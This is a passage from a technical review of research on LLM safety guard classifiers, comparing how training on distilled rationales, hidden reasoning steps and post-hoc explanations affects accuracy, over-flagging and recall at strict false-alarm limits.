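3. If all three new verdicts support changing the label, an expert reviews the change. The team keeps the new label if the expert confirms it and drops the item if not.
4. If the three verdicts are split, the item becomes "borderline".

This left 1,121,574 items, which the team cut to 811,897 to balance the labels and categories. The final set is 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline. (Step 3 is the only one that removes anything, yet about 797,000 items disappeared before the balancing. Experts can hardly have rejected that many one by one, so there was probably another filter that the paper doesn't describe.)

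Suppose the original label on a post quoting a slur is correctly "safe", but GLM-5.1 labels the post "unsafe" every time. An expert who knows the exception for quoted slurs will reject the change, and the post then drops out of the training set, although it is a counterexample that could teach the student the exception. If GLM-5.1 labels it "unsafe" only some of the time, the post becomes "borderline", even though the policy plainly allows it. So "borderline" marks posts that GLM-5.1 labeled inconsistently, and the policy isn't necessarily unclear about them. The paper also doesn't report whether GLM-5.1 rewrote its reasoning for these posts. If it didn't, the student learned to answer "borderline" from reasoning that supported a different label.

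When the verdicts match at the start, nobody checks the reasoning, so a bad reason for a correct verdict gets through, as it did with the label checks of 2023. The comparison doesn't cover the intent or the category either. And if the original annotators misread a post in the same way as GLM-5.1, the wrong label and the wrong reason both get through.

### Intent labels help slightly, prose hardly at all

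Every student in the comparison answered without reasoning at test time. The scores are F1, averaged over ten tests of prompts and seven of responses. The last two rows add the later stages of training:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Intent labels only | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on every item | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
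| Intent labels, reasoning on half the items | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on all borderline items and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| The same, then extra training on failed items | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The same, then preference training | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

Intent labels raised the average score by half a point. Prose rationales raised it by 0.4 points in the best arrangement and lowered it by 2.8 in the worst. In the best arrangement, the student gained 1.2 points on responses but lost 0.4 on prompts. Each score comes from one training run, and gains of half a point are no larger than the spread NVIDIA found between guards trained on different random subsets of 5,000 items.

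None of these students learned from bare labels. The simplest one was trained without intent labels or reasoning but apparently still learned the risk categories. The experiment therefore can't show what the categories contribute, although they are the more informative of the two structured labels.

### Trained to reason, asked not to

Liu and colleagues blame the loss from full reasoning on a mismatch between training and use. For content $x$, reasoning $r$ and labels $y$, a student trained on reasoning for every item learns

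$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, r)$$

In use, the student trained on reasoning has to predict the label from $P(y \mid x)$, with no reasoning to read, which it was never trained to do. On the HarmBench prompts, its F1 was 0.805, compared with 0.995 for the student trained with intent labels only. If every prompt in that test is harmful, as is usual for HarmBench, the student trained on reasoning missed about a third of them, and the student trained with labels only missed about one in a hundred.

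The explanation is plausible, but the paper omits an obvious test, letting the same student write its reasoning in use. A good score would suggest that the problem is the mismatch between training and use rather than the rationales themselves, and a bad score would suggest the reverse.

The lower score of the student with reasoning on half its items is harder to explain this way. It had about 400,000 examples of answering directly and still scored 1.6 points below the student with no reasoning. NVIDIA's dual-mode guard also trained on an even split, and it beat its label-only counterpart. The weighting problem described at the start may have caused the lower score. The training loss in *DT-Guard* sums over all tokens, so on items with reasoning, the reasoning greatly outweighs the labels.

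The best arrangement differs from that even split only in the borderline items, all of which now have reasoning. This changes roughly 22,000 items, less than 3% of the data, but the scores on individual tests moved a lot:

| Training | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent labels only | 0.665 | 0.874 | 0.995 | 0.798 |
| Reasoning on every item | 0.656 | 0.847 | 0.805 | 0.757 |
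| Reasoning on half the items | 0.638 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.772 |
| Reasoning on all borderline items and half the rest | 0.723 | 0.936 | 0.998 | 0.702 |

Liu and colleagues take the improvement as support for using reasoning selectively, on the difficult cases, but there may be a simpler explanation. If every borderline item comes with reasoning, the examples without reasoning are all labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The student then never practises giving "borderline" as a direct answer, and will probably stop giving it when it answers directly. The tests have only two classes, and the paper doesn't say how it counts a "borderline" answer. If it counts as unsafe, a student that gives it less often will flag fewer prompts. That would raise scores on ToxicChat and XSTest, where false alarms are a common problem, and lower them on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse.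 The results match this pattern, except for the gain on HarmBench. Training a student with no reasoning and no borderline items would show whether the reasoning mattered at all.

### Harder cases and the final score

The later stages sort the training items by how reliably the student handles them. It answers each item three times:

- If all three verdicts are right, the item gets no further training.
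- If all three are wrong, the student trains on extra copies of the item, with the teacher's reasoning.
- If one or two are right, the student's own answers become pairs of a correct and an incorrect one for preference training, much as in GuardReasoner.

Extra training on failed items added 0.4 points, and preference training added 1.4, more than intent labels and prose combined. As with GuardReasoner, only the verdict decides which answer counts as correct, and no student had preference training on labels alone, so the 1.4 points might not depend on the reasoning. Repeating the items that the student always gets wrong is also risky, because some of them will be mislabeled and the extra copies teach the student the teacher's mistake.

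In its developers' own tests, the finished DT-Guard has an average F1 of 0.886 on prompts and 0.870 on responses, compared with 0.852 and 0.863 for Qwen3Guard-8B, an Alibaba guard twice its size. The student trained with neither intent labels nor reasoning already beat Qwen3Guard-8B on prompts, with 0.855, so training on explanations didn't create the lead there.

DT-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard depends on how one scores Qwen3Guard, which also has a middle label. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored it both ways, and the 8B version's F1 on prompts was 0.765 under the strict reading and 0.837 under the loose one. Both figures are averages over six tests, weighted by size. DT-Guard's paper covers the same six, and with the same weights its scores average about 0.735 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.793 for the finished DT-Guard. Qwen3Guard-8B would therefore be ahead on *REALGUARD*'s loose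 scoring. The DT-Guard paper says that it used each rival's best setting on every test, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

### CoLaGuard turns the steps into hidden states

DT-Guard drops the reasoning in use, whereas CoLaGuard replaces it with a few computation steps that produce no text. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's data, which includes rationales that GPT-4o wrote after being shown the labels.

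A language model stores what it has processed in a list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally it uses that state to choose a word, which becomes its next input. In a hidden step, it skips the word and takes the state itself as its next input. CoLaGuard starts as a guard that writes a rationale before its label. Training then replaces the first written step of each rationale with a hidden step, then the second, and so on for up to six steps. A final stage removes any rationale text that remains. The hidden steps have no training targets of their own, so the guard learns them only through their effect on the remaining text and the labels.

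Models trained on words handle raw hidden states badly, so Sai and colleagues blend each state with a weighted average of the words the model was about to predict. F1 averaged 81.8 on a scale of 100 without the blending. The 8B guard with blending scored 83.78, against 83.77 for a GuardReasoner that writes out all its reasoning, and took 342 milliseconds per item instead of 4,408.

This is good evidence that a guard can match one that writes out its reasoning without doing so itself, but weaker evidence that the hidden steps contain reasoning. When Sai and colleagues cut the steps from six to none at test time, F1 fell to 80.9, and they conclude that each step contributes to the decision. But the guard had never been trained to answer with fewer steps and no text, so the drop may come from the same kind of mismatch that hurt DT-Guard's students. They also didn't train a guard on the same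 data with labels alone. Na (2026) made that comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 81.42 with labels alone and 81.35 with reasoning.

REALGUARD, a similar design with hidden steps, allows a closer comparison. The finished GuardReasoner 8B scored 83.95 in REALGUARD's tests. It scored 82.95 after further training to give its labels directly, and 85.02 after further training to use hidden steps instead. For the 3B version, direct answers scored slightly higher than the original guard's written reasoning, 82.98 against 82.52. So a guard trained on rationales can stop writing them and lose about a point or nothing, and hidden steps may more than make up for any loss. These are single runs. Both versions also started from a guard trained on rationales, so the results don't show whether it needed them in the first place.

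Reviewers also cannot read the hidden steps. Sai and colleagues warn that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from its training rationales, and that these may be harder to detect than in a guard that writes out its reasoning.

### LR-Guard writes its reasons afterwards

LR-Guard, presented in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), tries to restore the readable text without slowing the decision. Its teacher writes three passages about each prompt: the strongest case that it is harmless, the strongest case that it is harmful, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard adds 32 placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt, divided among the three passages, and is trained to bring its hidden states at those positions closer to the teacher's. When the teacher's verdict is wrong, training leaves out the comparison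 and gives the two opposing cases a quarter of their usual weight, rather than discarding the whole rationale.

The guard processes all the placeholders at once, then writes its verdict and a list of any unsafe phrases in the prompt. The version trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 88.9 on that dataset's test set, against the teacher's 89.1, and takes half a second per prompt instead of nearly ten. If a reviewer asks for the reasoning, a second set of trained weights converts the hidden states into three readable passages.

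These passages come after the verdict and never feed back into it, so a mistake in them can't change the outcome. That is convenient for an operator, but an accurate verdict doesn't show whether the passages are true. The second set of weights learned to reproduce the teacher's text. If LR-Guard flags a quoted slur because of the slur alone, but the teacher wrote about the tone of the post, the training rewards a passage about tone.

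The text could also come mostly from the prompt, which the second set of weights can also read. Islam and colleagues don't report what happens without the hidden states, but *REALGUARD* does for its own explainer, a separate small model that writes short explanations on request. Another language model judged 87.7% of the explanations for the 8B guard acceptable. The figure was 83.75% when the explainer saw only the conversation, and 59% when it saw only the hidden states. A model can evidently write mostly acceptable explanations without information about how the guard decided. Liu, Li and colleagues themselves say that an explanation's usefulness to a reviewer doesn't establish that it reflects what caused the decision.

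In a small human check of LR-Guard, one annotator reviewed 100 prompts. All three passages kept the teacher's meaning in 72 cases. The text's conclusion matched the guard's verdict in 85, so in the other 15 a reviewer would have read reasoning that didn't support the guard's decision.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden states matter by replacing the states for one prompt with those from another prompt that the guard had judged correctly. The guard generally became less confident in the right answer if the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident if it had the same label. The states therefore influence the verdict, but they could do so even if they held little more than a leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". The experiment also did not involve the written text.

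A better test would derive predictions from the text and check them. If the text says that a post is safe because its author is quoting someone else's slur, then rewriting the post as a direct insult should change the verdict, but replacing "my manager" with "my neighbour" should not. There would be some reason to trust the text as an account of the decision if such predictions held over many posts, and held more often than predictions from an explainer that had seen only the post and the verdict. LR-Guard's list of unsafe phrases would be even easier to test, by deleting the phrases and checking whether the verdict is still unsafe.

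## Swapping the reasons: which part of a rationale helps

A reason written after the verdict can help only through training, where it describes the item, supports the correct label, and gives the student thirty-odd extra tokens to learn. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, separated these factors by keeping every label fixed and swapping the reasons. Their preprint, from the company Fiddler AI, also repeats each training run 9 to 15 times, whereas most of the comparisons so far rest on one run per classifier.

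### One student, with and without a reason

The student is the Ettin decoder, a language model with 400 million parameters. It learned from 29,095 user prompts in Aegis 2.0 that human annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. One version learned to write only the verdict, and another learned to write the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason.

Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Instruct wrote the reasons. It was given each prompt with its human label and told to describe the specific request and why it warrants that label. GPT-4o was also shown the labels when it wrote the rationales for GuardReasoner. For a harmless question about local traffic, Ministral described a request for travel information and called it a neutral inquiry about public infrastructure. Neither the teacher nor the student received a written policy, so the reasons could be based only on a general idea of harm.

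The researchers trained each version in two ways. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to its layers, which here contain about 8 million weights. Full fine-tuning updates all 396 million of the original weights.

On 1,709 test prompts from Aegis 2.0, adding the reason raised balanced accuracy with LoRA from 78.7% to 82.7%, a gain of about 68 prompts. Both versions were run with the same nine random seeds, and the student trained on reasons scored higher with every seed, by 1.2 to 6.6 points. With full fine-tuning, the score rose from 81.3% to 82.6%. This 1.27-point gain is smaller than the 1.66 points the experiment could reliably detect, so the result doesn't establish that reasons help under full fine-tuning.

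The LoRA result is slightly surprising. The verdict is only one of about 37 tokens the student has to learn for each prompt, and it gets no extra weight. That arrangement did harm in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

### Larger gains on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues also tested the students on three other collections. WildJailbreak consists of synthetic prompts, harmful and harmless, many of which disguise their purpose. ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot. OR-Bench has 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 655 toxic ones to catch a classifier that passes everything. The first three columns of scores are balanced accuracy, and all figures are percentages:

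| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench harmless, flagged | OR-Bench toxic, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, verdict only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| LoRA, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict only | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, verdict and reason | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
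| Ministral 8B, prompted for a verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
| Ministral 8B, prompted for both | 77.1 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 | 93.1 |

Training on reasons helped much more on OR-Bench and WildJailbreak than on Aegis 2.0. On OR-Bench, it cut the LoRA student's over-flagging by more than half, and the student also caught more of the toxic prompts. On WildJailbreak, students trained on verdicts alone were not far above chance, and reasons added 13 points under LoRA and 11 under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had gained very little from reasons on familiar prompts, so a team that tested its guard only on Aegis 2.0 could have concluded that the reasons weren't worth the effort.

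ThinkGuard, which also writes its reason after its verdict, similarly gained on unfamiliar benchmarks and lost a little on the one it had trained on. In another test, Alderete and colleagues converted the Aegis prompts to capitals. The students trained on verdicts alone lost 16 to 19 points, and those trained on reasons lost about 8.

However, over-flagging varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for the two LoRA students on OR-Bench was about 15 points, so the 95% interval for the 37-point drop runs from 24 to 50 points. The 11.5-point drop under full fine-tuning could be due to chance. Some of the single-run differences in over-flagging that other papers report may also be due to chance.

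Even the best of these students flags more than ten times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as the prompted 8B model. The 8B model is about twenty times larger, and its training data may have included the test collections. On WildJailbreak, it also received up to 211 tokens of each prompt, while the students received only the first 128. Four-fifths of the disguised harmful prompts are longer than 128 tokens. The difference in input length doesn't affect comparisons between the students in the table.

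The results for an encoder make the reasons look less necessary. An encoder reads a text in both directions and can't write sentences, so it learned from the labels only. With full fine-tuning, the Ettin encoder, the same size as the decoder, scored 84.6% on Aegis 2.0, 69.6% on WildJailbreak and 82.4% on ToxicChat. It flagged 27.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. It matched or beat the decoders trained on reasons on every benchmark except ToxicChat, although it had the advantage of reading up to 256 tokens. For a team that wants only verdicts, changing the type of model may help as much as adding explanations.

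### What each substitute removes

To find out which part of the reason helped, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA student with three substitutes. The first was the same sentence of average length after every verdict, stating only that someone read the text and gave it this verdict. The second was the teacher's reason for another training prompt, chosen regardless of label. The third was the teacher's reason for another prompt with the same label.

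| Text after the verdict | What it removes | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept | OR-Bench harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | the whole reason | 78.7% | 0% | 66.0% |
| fixed sentence | content, agreement with the label, and the loss once learned | 78.2% | none | 58.1% |
| another prompt's reason, any label | content about this prompt, agreement with the label | 80.3% | 42% | 44.3% |
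| another prompt's reason, same label | content about this prompt | 81.1% | 60% | 40.7% |
| the prompt's own reason | nothing | 82.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

The loss shows why these are good controls. For a prompt $x$, a verdict $v$ and a reason with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the student minimises

$$-\log P(v \mid x)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(w_t \mid x, v, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The second term rewards the student for predicting the reason from the prompt and the verdict. Suppose the reason comes from a random prompt with the same label. Once the student has the verdict, nothing else in the prompt helps it predict the reason $r$, so

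$$P(r \mid x, v) = P(r \mid v)$$

If the reason can also come from a prompt with a different label, the verdict doesn't help predict it either, and the right-hand side is just $P(r)$. The student still learns what reasons generally look like, but a reason borrowed from another prompt teaches it nothing about the current one. Training rewards the student for picking out the features the teacher mentioned only when the reason is the prompt's own.

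The trained students' output fits this reasoning. The student trained on reasons swapped between prompts with the same label wrote stock sentences, using each for 23 test prompts on average and never for both verdicts. The student trained on reasons swapped regardless of label used each sentence for 100 prompts on average, and used most of its sentences for both verdicts.

Length can't account for the whole four-point gain, but it could contribute a little. The fixed sentence scored slightly lower on average than the verdict alone, though its runs varied a lot (a standard deviation of 3.8 points), which leaves a margin of about two points either way. If the gain came entirely from agreement with the label, the same-label reasons should have kept all of it, and the other borrowed reasons should not have helped. Neither kind of borrowed reason should have helped if the gain came entirely from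 the content about each prompt.

Both kinds of borrowed reason helped, but less than an item's own reason, so only part of the benefit depends on the reason being true of the item. It is unclear whether the reason also needs to agree with the label. Same-label reasons scored about 0.7 points higher than any-label ones, but Alderete and colleagues didn't test that difference, and the spread between runs implies a margin of error of more than a point. There is also little reason to expect agreement alone to help much, because the student receives the correct verdict before it predicts the reason, so a reason that merely fits the verdict repeats information it already has.

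Borrowed reasons had an even larger effect on over-flagging. The full drop on OR-Bench was 37 points, from 66.0% to 29.1%. Any-label reasons alone produced a 22-point drop, and same-label reasons a 25-point drop. Well over half of the improvement therefore appeared without any reason that was about the right prompt, so learning why a frightening phrase can be harmless does not explain the whole drop.

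These results are close to the limit of what the experiment can measure. The runs with substitutes used a later version of the software than the runs they are compared with. The researchers found no sign that the update changed training, but their checks could not rule out a shift of 0.16 points, which would be enough to remove the established gain from any-label reasons.

### Slower training as an explanation

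A reason about a different prompt may help because it makes the student learn the verdict more slowly. Alderete and colleagues took LoRA's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from earlier research and didn't tune it for the decoder. It was probably too high. When they retrained the verdict-only student at half the rate, its score rose by 1.67 points to 80.4%, practically the same as with any-label reasons at the original rate.

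A borrowed reason could act like a lower learning rate. Training caps the adjustment from each batch of prompts, and the verdict-only student hit that cap at almost every step. Because the student can't predict a borrowed reason, learning it would take up much of the capped adjustment and leave less for the verdict. The student learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred of the 1,818 steps, so that sentence would have had this effect only briefly, which is consistent with its lack of benefit.

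This would also help explain why LoRA gained more from reasons than full fine-tuning did. The researchers did tune both methods on the encoder, where LoRA's score rose by 1.88 points and caught up with full fine-tuning without any reasons. On the decoder, LoRA caught up when the students trained on reasons, which may partly have compensated for a bad setting. Alderete and colleagues suggest another explanation, that LoRA depends more than full fine-tuning on a training signal that continues to the end, which the borrowed reasons provide and the fixed sentence doesn't.

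Against the half-rate student, the gain from own reasons falls from 4.0 points to 2.3, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 3.5. This may still understate the gain, since the student trained on own reasons might also do better with a lower rate, which nobody tested. The comparison between own and same-label reasons is more reliable because both students used the same rate. Own reasons led by 1.6 points, or about 27 test prompts, which is the best estimate here of what content about the individual prompt adds.

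The results published so far don't show whether borrowed reasons help merely by slowing training or by giving the student general practice with the language of safety decisions. Training on encyclopedia sentences that are equally hard to predict could help distinguish these explanations. The encyclopedia sentences should work as well as borrowed reasons if the first explanation is right, and worse if the second is. The published results also include no WildJailbreak scores for the substitutes, so the largest gain from reasons under full fine-tuning remains unexplained.

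### The same words in a different order

An earlier experiment damaged the reasons in another way. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, kept each item's own rationale but scrambled its words. They trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales after seeing the answers. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, their published accuracies come to:

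| Training text | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Same words, shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |
| The rationale's 15 most influential words | not tested | 74.2% |
| 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | not tested | 64.8% |

Training on answers alone gave 64.9%. Rationales placed after the answer beat rationales placed before it in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

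Shuffling badly hurt the students that wrote the rationale first. They averaged 33% on QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions on which random guessing would get 50%. They had learned to produce jumbled words before every answer, and many evidently failed to produce a usable answer afterward. When the rationale came after the answer, the same shuffling lowered the average by about one point, and the students kept 86% of the gain. Fifteen words were enough for the full gain if the researchers chose the words that had most influenced a trained model's answer.

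Wadhwa and colleagues also varied the number of meaningless tokens before the answer, up to a few dozen. Adding tokens helped GPT-2 up to about 11, but not beyond that, and never helped as much as a real rationale. Alderete and colleagues found no benefit from their fixed sentence, but it came after the verdict, and only tokens before an answer give the model more computation for reaching it.

Students kept most of the gain when trained on shuffled rationales, which contain the item's own words but no longer make an argument. They kept about half of it with borrowed rationales, which make a coherent argument about something else. So the useful part of a rationale may be largely a list of relevant words, from which the student learns which features of the item go with the label.

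That would be bad news for the idea that rationales teach a student to interpret a policy. Consider two reasons for a verdict on a post that contains a slur:

- "The manager used the slur and the author reported it."
- "The author used the slur and the manager reported it."

Two rationales can contain the same words even though only one describes a post that is exempt under the earlier policy on quoted slurs. A student that learns equally well from rationales with their words shuffled may learn that "slur" and "reported" appear together in safe posts, without learning who must have done what for the exemption to apply.

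Commonsense questions may not need that distinction, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the shuffling with a content policy. The rationales also often contained the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues' printed example begins "The answer is B", and the letter B remains after both the shuffling and the selection of 15 words. Some of the benefit could therefore come from extra training on the answer. Only 5.7% of Ministral's reasons for the safety student mention the label word.

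Word order may also matter over short distances. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) studied models that read a rationale before answering a question and found that the useful signal is in short runs of neighbouring words. Encyclopedia text on the topic didn't reproduce the benefit. A short run can distinguish "not a threat" from "a threat", but it often doesn't show who is quoting whom. The experiment didn't train models on rationales, so it is only indirect evidence about what a student would learn.

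### Reassigned rationales in medicine

Martinelli, Papa and Pereira (2026, *Audit before you distill*) reassigned rationales between questions in a study of compact medical models. Alderete and colleagues report that coherent rationales matched to their questions improved a LoRA student more than rationales shuffled across questions. This agrees with the Aegis 2.0 result, where training on each example's own reasons worked better than training on reasons borrowed from other examples.

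But the student models in the medical experiment wrote their rationale before the answer. A model trained on rationales about the wrong patient will generate irrelevant text and then condition its answer on it, as the students with shuffled rationales did in the commonsense experiment. That interference, rather than a weaker training signal, could explain a poor result. Martinelli and colleagues also didn't control whether the borrowed rationale supported the same answer, so their comparison can't separate the effect of a rationale's content from the effect of its agreement with the answer. The comparison supports the general claim that the match between item and rationale matters, but it isn't a second test of the label-first result.

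### Reasons that agree with wrong verdicts

The LoRA student's reasons look convincing. Alderete and colleagues masked the words in each reason that name or paraphrase the label, then used a separate classifier to predict the student's verdict from the remaining text. Its predictions were correct for 97.6% of the test prompts.

This measures whether a reason fits the student's verdict, which may be wrong. The student's balanced accuracy was 82.7%, so it misjudged roughly 300 of the 1,709 prompts. The classifier failed to recover the student's verdict on only about 40. Even if all 40 were among the student's mistakes, more than 250 prompts would have a wrong verdict and a reason that supports it. A moderator who checked those verdicts by reading the reasons would find no mismatch.

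High agreement doesn't require a reason to be about the prompt. The student trained on same-label reasons used stock sentences for dozens of unrelated prompts, but it never used the same sentence for both verdicts, so someone with a list of its sentences could recover its verdict every time.

A reason can also be unsound even when it agrees with a correct verdict. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction in medicine, where a reasoning step can point towards the right answer and still get the medical facts wrong.

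Before training, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasons to see whether any would fit another prompt with the same label. None did, so those reasons were specific, but no one has checked whether the reasons are correct. The teacher, Ministral, was shown every label and never declined to justify one. The training data contains 165 prompts that appear with both labels, so Ministral defended both "safe" and "unsafe" for these, and its justifications for the wrong labels went into the training set.

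### The condition nobody ran

All the substitutes were irrelevant, and none was false in a consistent way. Take the earlier post, "My manager called me an X today. Where do I report him?" The label is "safe", and these are four reasons that a trainer might attach to it:

| Reason | About this post? | Supports the label? | Correct reading of the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The author quotes a slur in order to report it, which the policy allows." | yes | yes | yes |
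| "The author writes politely, and the policy allows polite posts." | yes | yes | no |
| "The user asks about local traffic, which is harmless." | no | yes | no |
| "The user asks how to build a weapon." | no | no | no |

The Fiddler AI experiment compared own reasons, which were meant to be like those in the first row, with borrowed reasons like those in the last two rows. It did not train any student on reasons like those in the second row, which are the dangerous kind.

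The errors in borrowed reasons are random, so they can't teach a false rule the way a repeated misreading of the policy can. The finding that borrowed reasons helped therefore isn't evidence that bad reasons are harmless. In mathematics, rationales written to fit a known answer have made student models considerably worse, as a later section describes.

The second row would also show why own reasons give an extra gain. Ministral had to describe each request and justify its label in one sentence, so its reasons also summarize the requests. A student might gain just as much from a summary with no justification, such as "The author asks where to report a manager". If neutral summaries, false justifications and correct ones all gave the same improvement, the student would be benefiting from the description of the post. If correct justifications did better on posts that depend on an exception,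 and false ones did worse than labels alone, the student would be learning the teacher's reading of the policy, whether or not that reading was correct.

That test would need several teachers and a dataset with a written policy, because the existing result comes from one teacher, one collection of prompts and students of one small size. It wouldn't need much money, since all the rented computing for Alderete and colleagues, including the 29,095 reasons, the repeated runs and the follow-ups, cost $88.60.

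## Safety detection at a strict limit on false alarms

F1 and balanced accuracy measure a classifier's performance at a single cut-off, usually a probability of 50%. A platform that checks millions of posts may be unable to use that cut-off, because nearly all its posts are harmless and even a low false-alarm rate produces a large number of false alarms.

Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on a benchmark in which half the posts are harmful. A platform then runs them on a million posts, of which only 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful:

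| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful posts caught | 81% | 95% |
| Share of harmless posts flagged | 1% | 15% |
| Accuracy on the benchmark | 90% | 90% |
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Harmful posts caught on the platform | 4,050 | 4,750 |
| False alarms on the platform | 9,950 | 149,250 |
| Share of the platform's flags that are correct | 29% | 3% |

Classifier B has a higher F1 than A, but on the platform it wrongly flags 139,300 more posts than A while catching 700 more harmful ones. A classifier that passes everything would have higher accuracy on the platform's own posts (99.5%) than A (98.9%).

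Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, argue that deployed classifiers often have to keep false alarms below 1%. They therefore measure recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. They raise the cut-off $\tau$ until at most 1% of harmless items have a score $s$ at or above it, then count the harmful items that still do:

$$\text{recall at } 1\% = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{where } P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless}) \le 0.01$$

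Detection at a strict limit on false alarms depends only on the order of the scores. A few harmless items with very high scores can raise the cut-off above the scores of many harmful items, which the classifier then misses.

### Where the score comes from

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token it could write next. The score compares the logits of the two labels at the point where the verdict goes:

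$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

A label-only classifier predicts the label from the content $x$ alone, so its score $s$ estimates $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)$. A rationale-first classifier writes a rationale $r$ before the label, so its score estimates $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$. The rationale usually supports one label, and in the training data that label nearly always followed. The student therefore learns to give that label a probability close to 1, even when it is unclear whether the post is unsafe.

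Take the post that quotes a slur to report a manager. Suppose a rationale-first student objects to the slur in three out of ten rationales and recognises the quotation in the other seven. Its score is 0.99 after the first kind and 0.01 after the second. The average is

$$0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.7 \times 0.01 \approx 0.30$$

An equally uncertain label-only student would score the post at about 0.30, well below a strict cut-off. The rationale-first student writes only one rationale, and if that rationale is wrong, it scores the quotation as high as open abuse.

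Averaging over several rationales would probably leave most wrong verdicts in place, with their scores still high. When Na resampled a reasoning guard's rationales, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs.

### Apple's comparison with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tested nine models on nine safety benchmarks, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. They fine-tuned one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on GuardReasoner's training data, so its reasoning was distilled from GPT-4o, which had seen the labels. They only prompted the other eight. These are the averages for six of the nine, in per cent:

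| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think, prompted | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B, prompted | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

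All nine models had higher recall at a 1% false-alarm rate when they answered without reasoning. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model would catch 2,000 of the 5,000 harmful posts without reasoning but only 690 with it, with 9,950 false alarms in both cases. At its default cut-off, the same model with reasoning would catch about 3,850 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 152,000 harmless ones.

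The first two rows are the most relevant to distillation. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's rationales cut the student's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by more than half when it wrote out its reasoning, but raised it by 8 points when it answered directly. The drop likely occurred because GPT-4o had to make every rationale consistent with the label, so the student rarely saw reasoning that left the verdict in doubt.

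The ordering of scores can fail badly, as it did on XSTest. The published rates imply that this benchmark contains 78 harmful responses and 368 harmless ones, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model caught none of the harmful responses at that limit, which means four or more harmless responses scored at least as high as every harmful one. Without reasoning, it caught 61 of the 78.

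Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token to see what the model would answer. For one harmless message, the model's estimated probability that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Among messages that ended as false alarms, the average probability rose steadily during the reasoning, but some rise was inevitable because the average included only those messages. The scores over all items are better evidence of the effect of reasoning. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model's scores were mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas many of its direct answers scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

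Reasoning can remove false alarms as well as create them. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new mistakes. This is a large improvement at the default cut-off, but performance at a strict limit on false alarms depends on how confident the model is in its remaining mistakes.

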